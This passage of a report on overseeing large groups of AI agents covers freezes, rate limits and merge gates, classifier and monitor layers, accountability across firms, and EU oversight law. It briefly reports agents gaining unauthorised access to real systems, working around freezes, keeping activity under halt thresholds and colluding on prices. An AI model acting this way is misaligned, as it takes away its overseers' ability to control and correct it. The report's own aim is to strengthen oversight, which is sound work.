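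Each trained agent left 100 times as much pheromone as an ant. The quantity alone doesn't explain the trails, because when 30 ordinary ants left equally strong traces, the group formed clumps instead. Fifteen trained agents were enough to control the group, but five were too few. Control failed when the ants hardly sensed pheromone and moved mostly at random. The training was also unreliable, since one run in ten produced agents that formed no trails.

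An overseer may therefore be able to steer a group by placing only a small share of its traces, provided the agents attend to them. A faulty agent could do the same, which is a reason to limit how much any one agent can write.

### Human operators and robot swarms

Experiments with people have given conflicting results on whether it is better to steer robots directly or through their environment. In *Human-Swarm Interaction* (Kolling, Sycara and colleagues, 2013), 32 people directed simulated robots that collected information from points on a map. Some selected groups of robots and gave them orders, while others placed beacons that changed the behaviour of every robot within range. The table gives averages for five-minute missions with 100 robots.

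| | Selecting robots | Placing beacons |
|---|---|---|
| Score | 779 | 627 |
| Instructions given | 56 | 39 |
| Robots affected by each instruction | 10 | 30 |
| Changes in robots' behaviour | 428 | 1,027 |

Beacons affected more robots than selection did, but often the wrong ones. Operators whose beacons affected more robots tended to score lower (a correlation of −0.45). Each additional 100 robots in the swarm lowered scores by about 147 points with beacons and 81 with selection, although Kolling and colleagues had given the swarms similar total capabilities. A simple program with no operator scored 847, mainly because it did well on the one map without obstacles. On the other maps it scored 695, compared with 719 for selection and 590 for beacons.

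In *Mixed-Granularity Human-Swarm Interaction* (Patel, Xu and Pinciroli, 2019), ten people used a tablet to make real robots push an object into a target area. They needed a median of 52 interactions when they could move only the robots, and a median of one when they could also drag a virtual copy of the object to its destination. A central computer tracked the robots and sent them their movement goals, so this swarm was not decentralised.

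The type of signal probably explains much of the difference. When operators moved the virtual object, they specified the whole result and left the method to the software. With a beacon, they specified only what nearby robots should do for the moment, so they had to keep making corrections. For programming agents, a failing test that defines the correct invoice total is more like the virtual object, while a general notice to "focus on invoices" is more like a beacon.

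Even with a clear goal, a group may leave part of its task undone. In another trial by Patel and colleagues, five robots had two objects to move and usually left the second in place until a person reassigned robots to it. An overseer therefore still needs a way to direct individual agents.

Steering is harder when hazards change. In *Designing Effective Human-Swarm Interaction Interfaces* (Wattearachchi, 2025), 31 people guided a swarm of robots to a target. They kept more than half the robots active in nearly 94% of tasks, but lost more robots when the hazards moved or spread than when they were simply scattered over the area.

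### From changing a task to stopping the agents

The table lists eight ways to intervene, from the gentlest to the most forceful. The first four change what agents find in the medium, and the other four restrict what they can do.

| Intervention | What it corrects | What it costs | How agents might misread it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add or remove tasks | Neglected or unwanted work | Someone has to notice the problem and describe the task | They assume a removed task was lost and create it again |
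| Change priorities | Useful work in the wrong order | Other work waits, and agents may crowd around the top task | They treat low priority as permission to skip a task |
| Make traces expire | Decisions based on old notes | Useful information disappears too | They take a missing note to mean that nobody has done the work |
| Give each agent its own store | Unwanted coordination and copied errors | Agents repeat work and cannot warn each other | They conclude from an empty store that they are working alone |
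| Limit the rate of changes | Floods of requests and fast-spreading errors | Urgent work slows down as well | They take a refusal for a fault and retry or look for another route |
| Require approval before merging | Faulty work entering the shared version | Reviewers' time and a queue | They take a delay for a rejection and submit the work again |
| Freeze the medium | Damage that is still spreading through it | Sound work stops too | They take the freeze for an outage and save up changes |
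| Stop the agents | Harm that continues outside the medium | Half-finished work and lost context | Their replacements treat leftover notes as current instructions |

Operators can prevent many misreadings of their interventions by posting the reasons where agents will see them. A cancelled task should stay on the board with the reason and the name of the person who cancelled it. A refusal should include the time when the agent may try again. A freeze notice should make clear that the freeze is deliberate, because agents trained to overcome obstacles may otherwise try to get around it.

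Removing a task does not stop an agent that has already started it. Paredes García notes that the state a blockchain agent reads may change before its action takes effect. When an agent submits its result, the record should therefore check again that the task is still open.

Separating agents' stores is a stronger intervention than it looks, since it eliminated the Tampere agents' joint successes. It may also make other interventions more effective. Brown and colleagues found that operators could shape a ring of agents more easily after each agent was limited to attending to the nearest one in front. Erasing traces achieves little if agents can soon replace them, as OpenAI's agents did after the switch to a fresh repository.

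A freeze preserves the evidence and lets agents keep reading, but it does not stop emails, payments or other actions outside the medium. Before lifting it, the operator should correct the record. If the traces that caused the trouble are still there, the agents will probably resume what they were doing, and any replacements will probably do the same. The operator should then readmit agents gradually and check their work against the current version, because 200 agents submitting their saved changes at once can cause a new problem.

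The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Multi-Agent Oversight and Control* lists circuit breakers, limits on agents' action rates and ways to keep agents from acting in unison among the work the foundation wants to fund. Engineers have long used some of these controls in ordinary software, but the controls' effects on large groups of agents are still a research question.

### How much can change before a stop

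Anthropic observes that present institutions assume that oversight at human speed is sufficient. A simple calculation shows why a group of agents strains that assumption. Suppose 200 agents each make three changes a minute, and it takes ten minutes to act on an alert:

200 agents × 3 changes per minute × 10 minutes = 6,000 changes

Somebody must then review or undo these changes. Reviewing all 6,000 at one minute each would take 100 hours. If the fault began an hour before the alert, there are another 36,000 changes to consider.

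The table shows how different controls affect the result. In this example, the merge gate keeps each change on the agent's own branch until the change passes a check. The gate can let through 20 changes a minute.

| Control | Changes made in ten minutes | Changes that reach the shared version |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6,000 | 6,000 |
| Limit of one change per agent every two minutes | 1,000 | 1,000 |
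| Merge gate | 6,000 | 200 |
| Rate limit and merge gate | 1,000 | 200 |
| Automatic freeze one minute after the alert | 600 | 600 |

With the gate alone, 5,800 changes are still on separate branches, where the operator can delete or retest them without repairing the shared version. The operator still has to review the 200 that got through, because the check they passed may have missed the fault.

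Both controls slow normal work. The rate limit cuts the agents' maximum output to a sixth. The gate passes one change in thirty, so its queue grows by 580 changes a minute unless the agents slow down. The agents could clear the queue by combining 30 changes into each submission. The operator could then reverse ten minutes of work in 200 steps, but a reviewer would again have 6,000 changes to read.

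An automatic freeze can stop the group faster than a person can, but false alarms also trigger it. Ten false alarms a day, each stopping the group for ten minutes, would take up about 7% of its working time. That may be acceptable if errors spread quickly. Even 600 actions are too many when nobody can reverse them, as with payments, so such actions should always require approval.

### The layers around 1,000 agents

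The 1,000 agents that reproduced the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in November 2026 worked within several such controls. Martin describes four layers around them:

1. Each agent ran on its own isolated machine with no internet access.
2. A single gateway connected the machines to everything outside them, including the language model, the shared repository and the database.
3. A classifier, a program that sorts actions into acceptable and unacceptable ones, checked every command and file edit before it ran.
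4. A separate monitor later reviewed all of the team's actions.

The grader on the main branch protected the quality of the proof, and the four layers limited what the agents could do while producing it.

The layers compensate for each other's failures. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes three earlier incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. A mistake in setting up an outside company's test environment had given the models internet access, and Anthropic had deliberately run them without their usual cybersecurity safeguards. In the 1,000-agent run, the classifier would still have checked each command if a similar mistake had been made in the isolation. The later review could not prevent an action, but it could look for harm the classifier had missed, including patterns spread across many agents.

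If the classifier checks every command, it will probably block some harmless ones. If each agent ran one command a minute for the full 28.7 hours, the classifier would check about 1.7 million commands. If it wrongly blocked one in 1,000, there would be about 1,700 wrong blocks, an average of fewer than two per agent. That is tolerable when the blocked agent only has to retry once, but it would not be if every block stopped the whole group.

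The work was spread over 1,000 machines and one lead assigned parts of it, but the power to stop it remained central. Because every call to the language model went through the gateway, closing it would have stopped all the agents from choosing another action or changing the shared record. A command already running could have finished, but only inside its own machine. This design makes the gateway a single point of failure and requires one organisation to control every agent's connection.

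## Settling who answers for agents with different owners

When a shop, its contractor and a testing firm all run agents on the same job, no single gateway can stop every agent. If a customer loses money, somebody has to repay it. An agent may count as responsible in the formal sense of k-oversight, but it has no money of its own and nobody can dismiss it, so a person or an organisation has to answer for what it did.

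### Three tiers of governance

Reid and colleagues sort deployments into three tiers by the minimum set of rules that binds any two interacting agents. An organisation enters a tier by choosing where to deploy its agents.

Under **singular governance**, one organisation owns every agent and can give them permissions through the same system it uses for its staff. Authorisation can still fail if an agent that lacks a permission asks one that has it to act on its behalf, a problem called the "confused deputy". Language models are prone to this because they tend to treat requests from other agents as legitimate. Sub-agents may also keep running after the agent that started them has stopped, so shutting down an agent should also shut down every sub-agent below it. The main difficulty for oversight is the amount there is to review. Reid and colleagues suggest capping each reviewer's workload and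 testing reviewers with planted errors.

Under **federated governance**, several organisations accept common rules and share some infrastructure. Reid and colleagues compare this to a flight from Sydney to Singapore, which is routine because two national regulators work within one international framework. Each firm authorises its own agents, but another firm may ship goods or book staff before anyone notices that an agent exceeded its authority. Each firm sees only its own agents' activity, so the group needs shared monitoring.

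In **open environments**, agents deal with unknown parties, and no common rules bind them. On Moltbook, a social network for agents, security researchers could identify only about 17,000 human principals behind more than 1.5 million agents. An organisation can restrict its agents to a few harmless actions, or let them deal only with agents that follow the same voluntary standards. The standards for agents' credentials are fairly mature, but no widely trusted body issues the credentials. Websites once had a similar problem, which Let's Encrypt largely solved by issuing free security certificates automatically.

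### One delegation chain

Suppose the shop wants its checkout to accept yen. Its agent hires a contractor's agent, which hires a testing firm's agent to try out refunds.

| Hand-off | Authority passed on | Record kept | Who can revoke it | Where responsibility can be lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shop's manager to shop's agent | Spend €2,000, change the checkout code and issue €500 in test refunds | The shop's permission system, with the manager's name | The manager | Several people share the agent's account |
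| Shop's agent to contractor's agent | Change the checkout code and issue the refunds | Terms that both firms sign, and each firm's log | The shop can withdraw access, and the contractor can stop its agent | The firms mean different things by "tested" |
| Contractor's agent to testing firm's agent | Issue the refunds only | Both firms' signed logs, with the shop's task number | The contractor can end the job, the testing firm can stop its agent, and the shop can block refunds | The shop may not know that the testing firm is involved |

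Each delegation passes on less authority than the one before, as Reid and colleagues recommend. If the testing agent asks the contractor's agent to change the code, the contractor's agent should check that the shop has authorised the change.

Revoking authority is harder than granting it. In an example from Reid and colleagues, a company mistakenly authorises its purchasing agent to spend $20,000 and corrects the limit to $10,000 during a negotiation that lasts several days. The agent checked its limit only at the start, so it agrees to a price above the new limit. The company's only practical recourse is the marketplace's dispute process. A check just before the purchase would have prevented this, and a cooling-off period would have given the company time to cancel.

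The same thing could happen with the shop's refunds. Suppose the testing agent issues two €5 refunds a minute and the shop cancels its permission. If permissions last all day and the agent never checks whether its own is still valid, it can spend the full €500 in 50 minutes. If they expire every 15 minutes, it can spend at most another €150. If the agent had to check with the shop's system before every refund, the shop would lose almost nothing, but testing would stop whenever that system was down.

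Signed logs make it easier to work out later what happened. A signature shows that a firm endorsed its record, but not that the record is true, so the shop should compare the testing firm's log with its own payment data.

Suppose customers receive yen refunds 100 times too large. The contractor's agent assumed that yen, like euros, divide into hundredths, and the testing agent tried only euro refunds because nobody had specified the currency. Reid and colleagues give three reasons why tracing a cause can fail: the records are incomplete, the decisive step is hard to identify, or there was no decisive step because several reasonable actions combined to cause harm. They suggest assigning accountability to particular roles in advance, because better records cannot solve the last problem.

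Here, the contracts could make the shop answerable to its customers, the contractor answerable to the shop for its own agents and any it hires, and the testing firm answerable to the contractor. A customer who lost money would then only need to claim from the shop, while the firms argued about fault among themselves. The shop would still bear the loss if the contractor went bankrupt, so it might also require the contractor to carry insurance.

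### A market with boundaries

Contracts work best when the firms know each other. *Distributional AGI Safety*, by researchers at Google DeepMind, proposes rules for much larger groups of agents that trade with one another. It mainly addresses the risk that artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do any task people routinely do, will first appear as a "patchwork" of specialised agents. Cheap specialised agents are often better value than one expensive general model, so businesses have a reason to combine them. Testing each agent alone could miss what they can do together, and there may be no clear moment when the combination becomes generally capable.

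The paper argues that overseers may find it easier to regulate transactions between agents than the hidden reasoning of a single powerful model. Its proposed market has these main rules:

- Agents reach outside data only through approved gateways, and a person checks payments and other actions that affect the outside world.
- Each agent has a permanent identity linked to its legal owner. This includes agents that other agents create.
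- A ledger records transactions and decisions in a way that makes later changes detectable.
- Agents build reputations and lose access if they breach trust.
- Before taking on a high-stakes task, an agent deposits a bond, which it forfeits if an independent AI overseer finds that it acted maliciously or negligently.
- Automatic controls slow or halt trading when activity becomes abnormal.

The overseer's accuracy matters as much as the size of the bond. Suppose an agent can gain €1,000 by cheating and has a one-in-five chance of being caught. If it keeps the gain either way, the bond must exceed €5,000 to make cheating unprofitable on average. But if the overseer wrongly convicts honest agents in one job out of 100, a €5,000 bond costs them an average of €50 per job, and honest agents that earn less than €50 per job will leave the market.

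The paper acknowledges that the market is useful only if it affects the outside world, and that every connection to that world is also a way to cause harm. It also acknowledges that agents could overwhelm or manipulate the people who approve their actions. To address these weaknesses, it proposes starting with narrow uses and comparing several designs.

Agents might also keep their activity just below the level that triggers a halt. The paper proposes keeping those levels secret, as financial auditors do with some of their tests. But a firm whose agents were halted could not then check whether the operator had treated it fairly. An independent body with access to the secret levels could hear appeals.

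One owner can abuse a reputation system by registering many agents that praise each other. Linking agents to their owners would let the market discount such praise, but an owner with several companies could still evade this. To detect collusion, the paper suggests looking for circular trades and signs of price-fixing. This may catch crude schemes but could miss silent price-matching like that in Anthropic's pricing game.

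Safety checks also cost money, so careful agents may lose business to careless ones. The paper proposes certifying agents in the hope that buyers will pay more for certified ones. Buyers have less reason to do so when the harm falls on someone else, which strengthens the case for the paper's other proposal, compulsory insurance with premiums that reflect risk.

The most serious objection is that whoever controls the market's registry, ledger and halt mechanism could disable them or use them against competitors. The paper recognises that powerful people, or the patchwork itself, might take control of this infrastructure, but offers no specific design to prevent it. It also notes that many of its other measures still need development.

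### What European law requires

The European Union's AI Act already sets some duties of human oversight. The European Commission's *Article 14*, the official text as amended in July 2026, covers "high-risk" systems. Their providers must design them so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use, with measures that suit the risks, the context and the system's autonomy. The people in charge must be able to:

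- understand the system's abilities and limits, and monitor it for faults;
- stay aware of the tendency to rely too much on its output;
- interpret that output correctly;
- ignore, override or reverse it;
- intervene, or stop the system in a safe state.

These duties apply to only some agents. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) classifies agents that screen job applicants or assess creditworthiness as high-risk, but does not list ordinary coding agents among them, so the shop's yen project would probably fall outside Article 14.

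Suppose an employer's agent ranks job applicants using scores from a skills-testing firm's agent and reports from a reference-checking firm's agent. The employer's reviewer can override a rejection, but may not be able to understand it if the reason is in another firm's log. If 400 rejections arrive in an eight-hour day, the reviewer has an average of 72 seconds for each. The reviewer can stop the employer's agent but not the other two, which may keep passing the same error to other employers.

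The boundaries of such a system are also unclear. Nannini and colleagues report that earlier legal research found that the Act's assumptions of separate products, stable risks and fixed roles hold less well when agents adapt and delegate. The provider must identify oversight measures before putting a system on the market, but an agent might choose its partners only after it is in use. However, Nannini and colleagues argue that agents clearly meet the Act's broad definition of an AI system. If one company sells a group of agents as a single product, Article 14 could fit that product reasonably well.

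The oversight duties will not apply until 2 December 2027 for systems used in listed areas such as recruitment, and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026. Under the original schedule, the whole Act would have applied by August 2027. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act, cites late technical standards and delays in setting up national authorities.

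By October 2026, only one of the standards for high-risk systems had appeared, and it covered quality management. A company that follows these standards is legally presumed to comply with the corresponding rules, so developers have to work out more for themselves while the others are missing. Nannini and colleagues also found that, as of early 2026, the EU's AI Office had published no guidance specifically about agents.

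A separate code covers developers of general-purpose models. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) explains that each developer must assign four responsibilities internally: overseeing risk, owning it, supporting and monitoring its management, and providing assurance. These assignments clarify who answers for risk inside one company, but the code does not divide responsibility among the companies in a delegation chain.

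Soares (2026) reports in *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* that one of Google's Gemini models entered the systems of three real companies during a security test. EU officials say regulators already have the powers they need, but legal experts question how far those powers reach.

### One supervisor or several

A central supervisor could see the links between firms that each firm sees only in part, and could stop every agent at once. It could also apply one set of rules, and everyone would know whom to blame if it failed to act. These advantages are considerable when errors spread in minutes, because separate supervisors would have to find and persuade each other before acting.

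Several overlapping supervisors make it harder for one mistake, or one captured institution, to disable all oversight. They can also make better decisions. Suppose a supervisor has a 90% chance of stopping a real emergency in time and a 5% chance of wrongly halting the agents in any given month. If three such supervisors err independently, the results depend on how many must agree:

| Who can order a halt | Real emergencies stopped | Chance of a wrongful halt in a month |
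|---|---|---|
| One central supervisor | 90% | 5% |
| Any one of three | 99.9% | 14% |
| Any two of three | 97% | 0.7% |

Requiring two of the three to agree beats a single supervisor on both measures. But the advantage disappears if all three rely on the same faulty monitoring software, and waiting for a second opinion takes time. The supervisors must also monitor overlapping groups of agents, because if each sees only a separate third, none can correct another's mistakes.

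A federated group can combine the two approaches by sharing one identity registry, ledger and halt mechanism while giving several bodies the authority to use them. For example, any one body could order a ten-minute pause, but a second would have to agree to extend it. *Distributional AGI Safety* comes close to this mixture, as it proposes a central registry with several independent overseers. The registry and halt mechanism would still need backups and outside audits, because either could fail or fall under one party's control.

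This would be harder to set up in open environments. Reid and colleagues point out that no operator can halt a failure that spreads across many platforms, and no standards body has brought operators together to plan for one. It is also unclear what legal protection an operator would have if it ordered a halt that cost other firms money.
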